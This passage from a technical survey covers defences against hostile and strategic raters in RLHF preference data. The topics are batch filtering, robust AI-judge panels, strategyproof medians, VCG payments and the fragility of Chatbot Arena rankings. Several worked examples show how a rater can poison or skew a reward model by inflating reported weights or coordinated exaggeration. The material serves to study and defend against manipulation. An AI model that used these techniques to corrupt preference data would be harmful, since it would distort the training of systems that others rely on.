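| 100 | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.053 |

### Why each rater's labels must stay together

Collecting 100 labels per rater instead of 1 reduces the lowest possible error only if the developer knows which labels came from the same person. If someone shuffles the labels, 10% of them are still hostile, but the developer can no longer use each rater's count to identify the hostile raters. The data are then no better than one label per rater, and the lowest possible error goes back up to about 0.1. In this example, deleting rater identities from a preference dataset therefore makes it about ten times easier to manipulate.

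Collecting more labels from each rater also improves robustness without increasing the total number of labels. With 100,000 labels and identical honest raters, the ordinary sampling error is the same whether 100,000 people give one label each or 1,000 people give 100 each, but hostile raters can do about ten times less damage in the second design. Barreto and colleagues' bound leads to the opposite advice, favouring one label per rater, because it has to cover the differences between people. A developer who worries more about attackers than about missing someone's tastes should collect more labels per person. The calculation also assumes that an attacker can't raise ε by opening fake accounts.

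### Honest differences that more raters can't remove

Adding more labels or raters does not reduce the η term. Averaging removes differences that cancel out, but this model allows all honest raters to lean the same way. Suppose nobody is hostile and everyone picks A 65% of the time. If η is 5 points, the centre could be 60%, with everyone leaning towards A, or 70%, with everyone leaning towards B.

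Under sparse heterogeneity, a rater may deviate by any amount but only on a limited number of entries, so an entry-wise median can find the shared value on most entries. Here, each rater may deviate on every outcome, but the total deviation must be small.

Hostile raters can distort an estimate of the honest raters' average less than an estimate of the centre, and a developer may be content with that average. Chen, Li and Moitra (2020), in *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches*, prove a lemma about the distance between their estimate and the honest average. Combined with the stopping rule in their proof, it gives an error of order √ε·η + ε√(log(1/ε)/k). With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the first term is about 0.016 instead of 0.05. The honest average may itself be η from the centre, but that matters only if the centre is worth finding separately.

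A bigger problem is that η may be large for real preferences. Suppose half of the honest raters always pick the cautious answer and half always pick the direct one. The midpoint is 50% and every honest rater is 50 points away from it, so the bound is useless. The bound is informative only when most disagreement comes from variation in each person's own answers, for example when each rater picks A 62% of the time. Asking raters the same question twice, as proposed earlier, would show whether it does.

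The developer can keep η small by counting unusual raters as part of the hostile share. Raising that share, ε, by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to the bound at 100 labels per rater. But a method can then discard those raters completely, even if they are sincere, and still meet the guarantee.

### How batch filtering works

Qiao and Valiant's algorithm achieves the optimal order of error, but it estimates the probability of every possible set of outcomes. There are about a million sets for 20 outcomes and about 10³⁰ for 100. Their proof also requires the hostile share ε to be below 1/900. In *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, Jain and Orlitsky (2019) gave a polynomial-time method that works for any hostile share below one half. One application they mention is learning preferences from users, some of whom "may intentionally bias their feedback".

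Sets of outcomes matter because a hostile rater can look normal on every single outcome but not on a set of them. Suppose there are 20 equally likely outcomes and each rater gives 400 labels, so an honest rater chooses each outcome about 20 times, with a standard deviation of 4.4. A hostile rater chooses ten of the outcomes 26 times each and the other ten 14 times each. Each count is only about 1.4 standard deviations from 20, but the first ten outcomes together make up 260 of the hostile rater's 400 labels. An honest rater would choose those ten about 200 times in total, with a standard deviation of 10, so the hostile rater is six standard deviations out on that set.

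Jain and Orlitsky's algorithm looks for such sets:

1. For a set of outcomes, calculate the share of each rater's labels that falls in the set, and the variance of these shares across raters.
2. Subtract the variance that chance alone would produce, p(1 − p)/k, where p is the average share.
3. Search for the set with the largest gap between the two. A known approximation method finds a set with at least 56% of the largest gap without trying them all.
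4. If the gap is small, stop and return the average of the remaining batches.
5. Otherwise, score each batch by its squared distance from the median share on that set, with a score of zero for batches near the median. Delete batches at random, with probability proportional to their scores, until the total score is low enough. Then start again with the remaining batches.

If 10% of raters in the example follow the hostile pattern, the variance on the set of ten labels is about 26 squared percentage points, compared with about 6 from chance alone. The subtraction in step 2 is necessary because chance variation differs between sets. A set with half of the probability varies by chance about five times as much as a single label with 5%, so the set with the largest raw variance might contain nothing suspicious.

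Honest batches can also be far from the median by chance, so the deletion step will sometimes remove them. The proof shows that, with high probability, the honest batches' total score is at most one twentieth of the level at which deletion stops, so each deleted batch has at least a 95% chance of being hostile. When 10% of raters are hostile, at least 98% of the honest batches remain.

The error is of order η + ε√(log(1/ε)/k), plus ordinary sampling error. This exceeds the lower bound by a factor of about 1.5 at ε = 0.1, but the constants are much less favourable. For identical honest raters, the proved bound on the sum of the absolute errors is 100ε√(ln(6e/ε)/k). With 10% hostile raters and 100 labels from each rater, this bound is 2.3, which guarantees nothing because the sum can never exceed 2. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 51,000 labels from every rater. The number of raters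 required also grows with the number of outcomes. For 100 outcomes and 10% hostile raters, it is about 4,300 if the unspecified constant is 1.

### Simulations with up to 49% hostile batches

The filter did much better in simulations than its constants suggest. Jain and Orlitsky compared it with a plain average of all batches and with an oracle that is told which batches are hostile and leaves them out. With 40% of batches hostile and 1,000 labels per batch, the filter's error was close to the oracle's and orders of magnitude below that of the plain average, for every number of outcomes they tried. The filter still recovered the distribution accurately with 49% of batches hostile, though its error grew roughly in proportion to the hostile share. As they added batches, the oracle's error kept falling while the filter's levelled off, as the lower bound predicts.

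They also varied how far the hostile batches were from the truth and reported results for the most damaging distance. Batches far from the truth were easy to detect, and batches very close to it did little harm. The most damaging batches were in between, like those from the raters in the earlier example who picked A 56 times in 100.

These simulations used far more data than a labelling project would have. The test with hostile shares up to 49% used 80,000 honest batches of 1,000 labels, or 80 million honest labels. Jain and Orlitsky chose the algorithm's settings with a small simulation, and the algorithm must also be given the hostile share. None of their four experiments varied how much honest raters differ from one another, and those differences are probably the main difficulty with people. Like the methods for wrong labels, the filter can't tell a consistent honest minority from bad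 data.

When half or more of the raters are hostile, no method can determine which group is honest. Qiao and Valiant mention two alternatives from related work. An algorithm can return a short list of candidate answers, or the developer can use a small amount of trusted data to choose between them. The trusted data could be a few hundred comparisons labelled by people the developer knows.

### Outcomes with a known shape

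The number of raters can be much smaller if the outcomes have a natural order and their probabilities change smoothly, as they might for scores or prices. Chen, Li and Moitra (2019), in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, assume that a few polynomial pieces can approximate the distribution. The method then only has to check sets made up of a few unbroken ranges, such as "scores from 20 to 40", instead of every set of outcomes. This check would miss a hostile rater who reports every second score slightly too often, but that does little harm because fitting a smooth curve removes the zigzag.

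Their 2019 method was slow when the target error was close to the optimum. The 2020 paper combines the same idea with Jain and Orlitsky's comparison of variances to get an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. It also replaces random deletion with gradual reweighting. Each round multiplies a batch's weight by 1 − (its score / the highest score), so the most suspicious batch's weight drops to zero and the others lose a share of their weight in proportion to their scores.

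For d outcomes and a curve made of s polynomial pieces of degree g, the number of raters needed grows like s²g²·log³(d)/ε² instead of d/ε². This helps only when there are very many outcomes. For a million outcomes, log³(d) is about 2,600, so the saving is large if the curve has few pieces of low degree. For a 100-point scale, log³(d) is about 98, so there is no saving. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (2020) extends the approach to wider classes of distributions and to binary classification. Binary classification is closer to preference data, because a comparison between two answers also has one of two labels and the right prediction depends on the answers' features.

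### Panels of AI judges

Raters can also be language models. Developers often ask a panel of models to score an answer on several attributes, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and then average the scores. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, replace the average with the geometric median. RoPoLL starts from the average score vector, weights each model by one over the distance between its scores and the current estimate, recalculates the weighted average, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

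AI judges can produce arbitrary scores without hostile intent. For example, if a judge's reply doesn't follow the required format, the software may record zero for every attribute. This happened for 0.6% of scores on HelpSteer 2, a dataset of answers with human ratings, and 3.4% on its multilingual successor, HelpSteer 3. The smallest judge failed to follow the format on 33% of the HelpSteer 3 examples.

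Suppose N judges score d attributes, an average share ε of their scores is arbitrary, and σ measures the ordinary error of a working judge. For any margin t between 0 and 1/2 − ε, Acharya and colleagues prove that RoPoLL's error is at most

(1 − ε − t)/√(1 − 2ε − 2t) · σ(3.6√d + √(8 log(2(1 − ε)/t)))

with probability at least 1 − exp(−Nt²/2). Adding judges raises this probability but doesn't lower the error bound. With three judges, five attributes, ε = 0.1 and t = 0.3, the theorem says that the error is below 16σ with a probability of at least 13%. Two score vectors on HelpSteer 2's scale of 0 to 4 can't be more than 8.9 apart, and the judges' typical errors were around one point per attribute, so the theorem guarantees nothing for such a panel.

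RoPoLL also combines the scores for each answer separately, so each judge contributes one observation at a time (k = 1 in the untrusted batches setting). A judge that returns zeros for a third of all answers would be easy to identify from its full record, but RoPoLL does not use that record. Filtering out whole judges, or at least giving less weight to those that fail often, would be a natural improvement.

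### What RoPoLL gained in tests

Acharya and colleagues collected scores from 13 open-weight models with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, formed four panels of three, and replaced up to 50% of the individual scores with bad ones. They treated the human or GPT-4 ratings in each dataset as the truth.

RoPoLL's most realistic large gain came when the researchers replaced scores with random extremes, setting each attribute to either its lowest or its highest value. With 30% of HelpSteer 2 scores replaced, a panel of judges totalling 38 billion parameters had an error of 1.18 with RoPoLL and about 1.45 with the plain average. A single 675-billion-parameter judge had an error of 1.55, but there were no other judges to offset the 30% of its scores that were replaced, so this comparison is weak evidence about the value of small judges in normal use. An attribute-by-attribute median did worse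 than RoPoLL on random extremes and about as well on the other types of corruption.

When the researchers replaced scores with zeros or with the reverse of the true score, RoPoLL and the average differed little. When they used values far outside the scale, the average's error reached 4,951, while RoPoLL's reached 9.2. A developer could prevent most of this damage by rejecting any score above 4. The paper's theorem that a single bad judge can shift the average without limit also depends on scores having no maximum.

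With no added corruption, RoPoLL's error was typically 0.9% higher than the average's, and at most 6.4% higher. The increase is small, but it means that the evidence for preferring RoPoLL comes from tests in which the researchers added failures.

### When judges fail together

A panel of three can withstand one bad score but not two. The experiments corrupted each judge's scores independently, so two or more judges failed on the same answer only by chance. Real judges may fail together, for instance when an unusual prompt confuses them all. The table shows how often at least two of three judges would fail in each case.

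| Share of each judge's scores that fail | Separate failures | Failures on the same answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 10% |
| 30% | 22% | 30% |

At the natural failure rate on HelpSteer 3, shared failures would defeat the panel about ten times as often as separate ones.

Acharya and colleagues found average correlations between judges' scores of 0.49 on the two HelpSteer datasets and 0.71 on UltraFeedback, whose reference ratings come from GPT-4. They conclude that three judges are worth only about one and a half independent ones, and that adding more helps little. These correlations overstate the problem, because two accurate judges agree whenever they both recognise a good answer. A better measure is the correlation between judges in which answers they score far from the reference rating. This was still between 0.45 and 0.53, although mistakes in the reference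 ratings may explain some of it.

Their theorem for correlated judges gives a success probability of 1 − 1/(t²N′), where N′ is the effective number of independent judges. Since t must be below one half, the theorem guarantees nothing unless N′ is above 4. With a correlation of 0.45, N′ can never exceed 2.2, however many judges the developer adds. The main text states that the guarantee remains meaningful for three judges, but an appendix states that it fails at that size.

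Shared bias can also skew a panel's scores without any obvious failure. On UltraFeedback, three Claude 4.5 models scored truthfulness 0.70, 0.76 and 0.80 points below the reference on average, on a scale of 1 to 5. A panel of these three would score about three quarters of a point too low by that standard, whether the developer used the average or the geometric median. Acharya and colleagues didn't use these models in their panels, but judges with similar training could easily share such a bias. Comparing the judges with each other can't reveal it, so the developer would have to check the panel against human ratings on a sample of answers.

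## Strategic raters and the Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Defences against hostile raters need an honest majority, which may not exist if raters misreport to get the result they want. But such strategic raters have no reason to lie if the method is strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

Suppose five raters want the reward model's weight on length to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and each wants the final weight to be as close as possible to their own ideal. If everyone reports honestly, the mean is 0.52, but the last rater can move it to exactly 0.9 by reporting 2.8. The median is 0.5, and the last rater can't move it closer to 0.9. Any report above 0.5 leaves the median unchanged, and any report below 0.5 moves it further away.

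Limiting the range of reports doesn't make raters honest. If the developer averages reports but accepts only values between 0 and 1, the two raters who want less than 0.5 will report 0 and the two who want more will report 1. The mean settles at 0.5, which happens to equal the median, but four of the five reports are false. But when everyone is honest and raters' ideals follow a normal distribution, estimating the centre equally well takes about 57% more raters with the median than with the mean.

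### From weights to responses

People who rate a language model care about its responses, not about the numbers inside its reward model. With more than one weight, a rater can then gain by misreporting even under the median. Suppose three raters have these weights:

| Rater | Length | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 3 |
| Third | 2 | 3 |

The median weights are 1 for length and 3 for caution. The model chooses between response A, with length 2 and caution 0, and response B, with length 0 and caution 1. Under the median weights, A scores 2 and B scores 3, so the model gives B. The first rater prefers A, which is worth 2 to them, to B, which is worth 1. They can't lower the median weight on caution, because the other two raters both report 3, but they can raise the median weight on length to 2 by reporting 2. A then scores 4 against B's 3, and the model switches to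 A.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask when a median can still keep raters honest. In their setup, each of k raters labels n comparisons that the developer has chosen. A rater's utility is the average reward that the rater's true weights give to the model's responses. Honest raters draw their labels from the Bradley–Terry model with their true weights, while strategic raters pick other weights and draw labels from those. The method is strategyproof if, for every rater, any false weights and any data from the others,

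(expected utility from honest labels) ≥ (expected utility from false weights).

It is ε-strategyproof if misreporting never gains a rater more than ε.

Under this definition, a rater with a 62% preference for the longer answer is supposed to pick the shorter one 38% of the time. Oddly, a rater with that preference who thinks harder and always picks the longer answer is misreporting, because those labels imply a much larger weight. Kleine Buening and colleagues define honesty through the weights rather than the individual labels to keep manipulation separate from the correction of random mistakes.

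### A feature nobody cares about

The developer wants to maximize welfare, the average of the raters' utilities. The obvious method is to fit each rater's weights, average them, and choose the responses that score highest with the averaged weights. A single rater can make this method fail, even without exaggerating a real preference.

In a version of the paper's example with ten raters, nine put a weight of 1 on accuracy and care about nothing else. The tenth puts a weight of 1 on mentions of a certain product and cares about nothing else. Nobody cares about bullet points. Response A scores 1 on accuracy and has neither product mentions nor bullet points. Response B is inaccurate, but scores 0.01 on product mentions and 1 on bullet points. If everyone reports honestly, A gets a total of 9 and B gets 0.01. If the tenth rater instead reports a weight of 10 on bullet points and zero on everything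 else, B beats A by 10 to 9. The tenth rater gains 0.01, while average utility falls from 0.9 to 0.001.

According to the published abstract, one strategic rater can cause "arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare". The paper defines welfare as average utility, but the proof in the March 2025 version uses the sum and limits how large the weights can be. Under those limits, the average loss in the proof's example shrinks as more raters join. It stays large only if the strategic rater can report ever larger weights, as the tenth rater does here.

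A method that protects the worst-off rater gives raters a different reason to lie. MaxMin-RLHF chooses the response whose lowest utility among the raters is highest. Suppose one rater has weights (1, 0), another has (½, ½), and the two responses have features (½, ½) and (¾, 0). With honest reports, the method chooses the first response, which gives both raters a utility of ½. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature by reporting (1, −1), their reported utility for the first response falls to 0. The method then switches to the second response, which raises the first rater's true utility to ¾ and lowers the second rater's to ⅜.

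The coordinate-wise median stops the bullet-point trick because nine of the ten raters give bullet points zero weight. It doesn't stop every manipulation, as the length and caution example shows.

### Why honesty can cost a factor of k

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare. More labels don't help, because the result holds even when the developer knows every reported weight exactly.

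The proof turns the choice of a response into an election. There is one prompt with several possible responses, and each response has its own feature, so a rater's weights can rank the responses in any order. Every rater gets a reward of 1 from their favourite, slightly less than 1 from their second choice, and almost nothing from the rest. A strategyproof way to choose a response would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule that has three or more possible winners and doesn't use chance must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their favourite.

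A dictatorship can be very bad for everyone else. Suppose the dictator likes A best and B almost as much, while the other nine raters like B best and A least. The dictator chooses A, which gives a total utility of 1, while B would have given almost 10. A rule with only two possible winners avoids dictatorship, but it fails whenever everybody dislikes both.

Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. Gibbard later proved that a randomized strategyproof rule must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules with two fixed possible winners. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite, worth 1, but share a second choice worth 0.99. The shared choice would give a total of 9.9, while picking a rater at random and giving them their favourite yields about 1. The two-winner rules could pick the shared choice, but if many responses could be the shared choice, at least one of them will almost never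 win.

The 1/k result is a worst case that assumes raters can rank the responses in any order. Real raters agree on a lot, so the typical loss should be much smaller. A better guarantee still requires either restricting what raters can want and what models can do, or accepting a little misreporting. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), which aims to give each group of raters influence in proportion to its size, takes the second approach. It measures a group's utility by how often the model gives the group's favourite answer. A group does best by naming its true favourite, and the method limits how much the group can gain by misreporting the rest of its ranking.

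### How the Pessimistic Median of MLEs works

Kleine Buening and colleagues do both. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, takes its name from maximum likelihood estimates, and it has four steps:

1. Fit each rater's weights by maximum likelihood on that rater's own labels.
2. Draw a confidence set around each fit, large enough to contain the weights behind the labels with high probability. Its width shrinks like √(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n the number of labels per rater.
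3. Consider every way of picking one list of weights from each rater's set, and take the coordinate-wise median each time. This gives a whole set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy (each rule the model could follow for choosing responses) by its average reward under the least favourable median in the set. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The last step is the pessimistic one. It guards against a policy that looks good only because the labels say little about it.

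Suppose there is a single weight, for answer length, and the five raters' weights are again 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. If each fit is uncertain by 0.1 either way, the median is between 0.4 and 0.6, so longer answers are better even in the worst case. If each fit is uncertain by 0.6, the median could be anywhere from −0.1 to 1.1. Either longer or shorter answers could then be worse, so the method stays neutral on length.

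### When the model can set every feature separately

The guarantees depend on the strong assumption that the average features the model's policies can achieve fill a hyperrectangle, a box in any number of dimensions. For example, if average length and caution can each range from −1 to 1, every combination of the two must be possible, including minimum length with maximum caution.

When each feature can vary independently within a fixed range (a box), the best policy sets it to its maximum if its weight is positive and to its minimum if its weight is negative. Only the sign of each median weight matters, so each feature is decided by a separate majority vote between "more" and "less". A rater who wants more length gains no influence by exaggerating, and voting for less could only hurt them. The median would therefore be exactly strategyproof if the developer knew the reported weights without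 error.

The box assumption removes the problem in the length and caution example, where the model had to give up caution to get length and the first rater lied to influence that tradeoff. If a response with length 2 and caution 1 were also available, the model would choose it, and all three raters would be as happy as possible.

Language models face such tradeoffs. An answer can't be extremely short and also cover every exception, and an answer with more factual claims has more chances to be wrong. With ten features, a box has 1,024 corners, and the model would need a policy for each. The assumption is easier to defend for a handful of deliberately chosen, independent style settings than for the thousands of features inside a language model.

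The link between the box and the majority vote also doesn't hold under ordinary training. Developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, so the size of the weight on length matters as well as its sign, and a larger weight gives longer answers. Suppose all five raters always prefer longer answers, but to different degrees. The middle rater could report 0.6 instead of 0.5, which raises the median to 0.6 and makes the answers longer. The opening example avoided this because each rater had an ideal weight and didn't want to go past it.

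### How much a rater can still gain

Developers have to estimate raters' weights from their labels, so even in a box the method is only approximately strategyproof. Suppose the vote on a feature depends on one rater, whose true weight is 0.05, and the standard error of the fit is 0.1. If the rater labels honestly, the fitted weight has the wrong sign 31% of the time. The rater can make this error very unlikely by pretending to care more about the feature.

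Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, rater i can gain at most

c · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

The coverage term κᵢ measures how well the rater's comparisons cover the features of every policy the model could follow. If the comparisons hardly ever differ in caution, κᵢ is large, because the labels reveal little about how the rater values caution. The rater can't change κᵢ, since it depends on the comparisons and not on the answers. Most bounds of this type need good coverage of only the best policy, but this one needs it for every policy, because a lie could lead the model to follow any of them.

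The theorem shows that the incentive to lie disappears as labels accumulate, but the constant c makes the bound too large to be useful for a dataset of realistic size. This constant contains the factor 2 + e^R + e^(−R), where R is the largest size a response's reward can have. The factor is about 5 when R is 1 and about 150 when R is 5. Suppose R is 5, there are 50 features that each range from −1 to 1, and the comparisons are well spread (uncorrelated feature differences with variance 1). With 2,500 labels per rater, the bound is about 150 even if every other constant is 1, although no rater could gain more than 10. Lowering the bound to 1 would take about 56 million labels from each rater.

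The method's welfare falls short of the best possible by at most

c √(d log(k/δ) / k) + c · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where κ* measures coverage of the best policy only. The first term is the gap between the median and the average, and it shrinks as raters join. The second comes from errors in the fits and grows with k. To keep it as small as the first, n has to grow like k³, so 100 raters would need about a million labels each, ignoring constants and coverage.

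The factor of k looks like an artifact of the proof, which replaces the raters' fitted weights with their true ones one rater at a time and adds up the possible changes in the median. But if every rater's fitted weight on a feature is within 0.1 of the truth, the median is within 0.1 of the true median, no matter how many raters there are. A more careful argument could probably remove the factor, though perhaps with a worse dependence on d.

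The same welfare bound holds if raters exaggerate to their own best advantage. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that a sensible rater never reverses the sign of a weight and at most inflates its size, and that this inflation makes the sign easier to estimate.

None of this has much experimental support. The March 2025 version of the paper contains only theory, and the published abstract mentions no experiments. A test would need simulated raters who search for profitable lies, and a weak search would make the method look more resistant to lying than it is. An and Du (2026) describe this problem in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, in their review of auctions designed by neural networks.

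### A minority that cares intensely

The median protects against exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel. This lowers average utility when a few people have much more at stake than the rest. Suppose 90% of raters find allergy warnings in recipes slightly annoying and give them a weight of −0.1, while 10% have allergies and give them a weight of 5. The average weight is 0.41 and the median is −0.1. If the warnings feature ranges from −1 to 1, the best policy includes as many warnings as possible, for an average utility of 0.41. A policy based on the median leaves them out, for an average utility of −0.41, which is worse than the 0 from a neutral policy.

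Adding raters doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same. This contradicts the first term of the welfare bound, which is supposed to vanish as k grows. That term comes from a lemma that the gap between the raters' median and their average shrinks like 1/√k if the raters are drawn independently from a distribution with light tails. The allergy population meets these conditions, since no weight is larger than 5, yet the gap stays at about 0.51, so the lemma is false as stated. The proof assumes that well under half of the raters lie more than a small distance below the mean, and here 90% do.

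The lemma assumes that each weight has the same mean and median across the population, as it would if opinions were spread symmetrically, and that enough raters are near that shared value. If half of the raters have a weight of −1 and half have a weight of 1, the average of a large sample is close to zero, but its median is whichever value more of the sampled raters have. In a box, though, welfare is good as long as the mean and median of each weight have the same sign, because the policy depends only on the signs of the weights.

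A developer can't fix this by accepting large weights that seem sincere, because someone with an allergy who reports 5 looks the same as someone whose honest answer is 0.5 but who exaggerates tenfold.

### Voting on one choice at a time

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) ask which methods are strategyproof once people report their weights, leaving aside how to estimate weights from labels. They treat a model's work as a series of choices between two responses. For each choice, the developer uses the reported weights to work out which response each person would pick, then combines these votes.

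Any rule for combining votes between two responses is strategyproof if an extra vote for a response never makes the model less likely to choose it. Simple majority is one such rule. This doesn't require a box, and it doesn't conflict with the 1/k result, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies only when there are at least three possible winners. With two, a rater can't gain by voting against their own preference. Exaggerating doesn't help either, because only the direction of each vote counts.

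A random dictatorship fits this scheme too. For each choice, the model follows a randomly selected person, so if 30% of people would pick A, it picks A 30% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single set of model weights can give each person the same average utility as this lottery would, either exactly or as closely as desired. They also prove that the lottery's welfare can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible. This again happens when a small group has a very strong preference and the majority leans weakly the other way.

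To see how often this happens, they fitted individual weights to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, the last with 2,387 raters. In all four datasets, the random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences and differed in strength. These results are encouraging for strategyproof methods, but the test may miss the people with the most at stake, because someone with a life-threatening allergy may make much the same pairwise choices as someone with a mild but consistent preference.

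Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that the usual pooled fit in ordinary RLHF is strategyproof if every rater always picks the answer they prefer. A rater who prefers an answer 62% of the time can gain by picking it every time, but a rater who already picks it every time cannot exaggerate any further.

This seems to contradict the finding that existing methods reward lying. One difference is that the methods in the earlier examples add up fitted weights, which have no upper limit. The result also assumes that the model, when used, chooses between the same pairs of responses as the raters did, and at the fitted rates. A model that instead gives the response with the highest reward can be manipulated. Suppose five raters label every pair of four responses. Three rank them B, A, C, D and two rank them A, B, C, D. B wins 13 comparisons and A wins 12, so the pooled fit ranks B first. If one of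 the two raters who prefer A picks both C and D over B, B's total falls to 11 and A comes first. An and Du's review covers this connection between preference learning and the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their pairwise wins.

To protect minorities, Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximising average welfare subject to a floor that nobody's utility may fall below. On the language model data, the welfare-maximising policy, ordinary RLHF and the random dictatorship each left some raters worse off than random answers would have. Floors prevented this but reduced average welfare, and the reduction came from a small number of people. However, the floors depend on the size of the reported weights, so raters could again benefit from exaggerating.

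### Making raters pay for their influence

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which raters give each answer a probability instead of picking one. The developer takes the lowest probability that any rater gives each answer and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the paper's example, one rater gives the first of two answers 0.6 and all the others give it 0.2, so its combined probability is 1/3. If the first rater exaggerates and reports 13/15, the combined probability rises to exactly 0.6, no matter how many other raters there are. Payments offer a way to take strength of feeling into account without encouraging this exaggeration.

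Their remedy comes from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, a standard tool of auction theory. The developer chooses the result with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports. Each rater then pays for the harm they do to the others:

fee = (the others' total distance from the result) − (their smallest possible total distance without this rater).

If distance means the squared difference, the result for the five raters from the beginning is the mean of their reports. Without the last rater, it would be 0.425. If the last rater honestly reports 0.9, the result moves to 0.52 and the rater pays a fee of 0.036. The result is still 0.38 from the rater's ideal, a loss of 0.144, so the total loss is 0.18. Reporting 2.8 would move the result to the rater's ideal of 0.9, but the fee would be 0.90. Honesty is the best option here, and Park and colleagues prove that it always is, whatever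 the others report. The result also has the highest total welfare, which the 1/k theorem rules out for strategyproof methods without payments.

Under this scheme, the allergy sufferers would get their warnings but would have to pay for them. The theorem measures everyone's preferences in the same units as the fee, so in practice a wealthy rater's wishes could count for more than a poor rater's. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could tax raters, or that an AI company could deduct the fee from their wages. Park and colleagues tested personalised and combined reward models on Reddit summaries, but they did not test the fees.

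Groups can also reduce their losses under the fee by exaggerating together. Suppose two raters want a weight of 1 and three want 0. With honest reports the result is 0.4, and each of the two loses 0.45, counting both distance and fee. If both report 1.6, the result rises to 0.64 and each loses 0.36, because each rater's exaggeration makes the other's look less harmful. The median would stay at 0 whatever these two reported. A developer who expects organised groups has a reason to prefer the median, even though it ignores intensity.

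Later work uses payments in several ways. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) also relies on VCG payments. *VickreyFeedback* (2024) uses an auction mainly to make preference data cheaper, and tests the data by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to an older family of methods, peer prediction, which pays raters according to how their answers relate to other people's and so needs no known correct answers. Peer prediction suits raters who would otherwise click at random to save effort, but it is a weaker defence against someone who wants to change how the model behaves, because that person may accept lower pay.

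## Tournesol, Chatbot Arena and feedback open to anyone

Medians across raters, reliability weights and fees all work better when the operator knows who is rating, but for some of the largest sources of feedback, the operator doesn't know. Anyone can vote on Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models, or on Tournesol, a volunteer project that scores YouTube videos, and ChatGPT users can rate answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People choose what to rate and how often, and one person may hold several accounts. Even when everyone votes honestly, the top of such a ranking can depend on a few votes.

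### Two votes out of 57,477

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks one or declares a tie. The platform fits a Bradley–Terry score for each model and ranks the models by score. In the fit, a vote for one model counts as two wins over the other, and a tie counts as one win for each.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes one would have to delete to change the leader. (This is a different team from the one behind SHIFT.) Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they use a shortcut:

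1. Fit the scores to all the votes and take the two models with the closest scores on either side of the cut-off, such as first and second place.
2. Use the derivative of the fit to estimate how much deleting each single vote would change the gap between them.
3. Delete the votes that narrow the gap most.
4. Refit the scores to the remaining votes and check whether the order has reversed.

If it hasn't, they move on to the next closest pair. The refit rules out false alarms. But the method can miss some fragile rankings, because votes that each matter little can matter a lot together. For the same reason, the set it finds may not be the smallest.

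| Platform | Who judged | Votes | Deletions that change the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) |
| Chatbot Arena | Language models | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) |
| Vision Arena | Public | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) |
| Webdev Arena | Public | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) |
| Search Arena | Public | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) |
| MT-bench | Language models | 2,400 | 40 (1.7%) |
| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) |

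The two models that swapped places on Chatbot Arena were both versions of GPT-4. The paper is inconsistent about which one led at first. Both deleted votes were losses by the version that rose, one to Vicuna-13b and one to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which are much weaker models. The researchers had GPT-5.1 judge the answers, and both times it judged that a typical user would have preferred GPT-4's.

The two labels that decided the ranking were not necessarily bad. The same method changes the top of a ranking of NBA basketball teams by deleting 17 of 109,892 games, and nobody mislabelled those results.

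### Why close scores are fragile

Suppose two models have each played 5,000 matches against the same equally strong opponents, with no ties. A model's score is then log(wins/losses), up to a constant. The runner-up has 3,600 wins and 1,400 losses.

| Leader's wins | Gap, in standard errors | Runner-up's losses to delete |
|---|---|---|
| 3,601 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 3,650 | 1.1 | 69 |
| 3,750 | 3.4 | 201 |

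In the first row, the leader has won one more comparison than the runner-up, so deleting two of the runner-up's losses would reverse the order. Any two of the 1,400 would have the same effect, whether or not they were mistakes. With a gap that small, a new set of honest voters would reverse the order almost half the time.

Chatbot Arena seems to have been close to the first row. Huang, Shen and colleagues also deleted votes at random 100 times. Deleting 1% of the votes changed the leader in 23% of trials, and deleting 0.1% changed it in 3%. Deleting a random share f of the votes shifts a gap by about √f of its standard error, so both results imply that the two GPT-4 versions were only 6% to 7% of a standard error apart. Deleting 1% at random never changed the leader on any other platform in the table.

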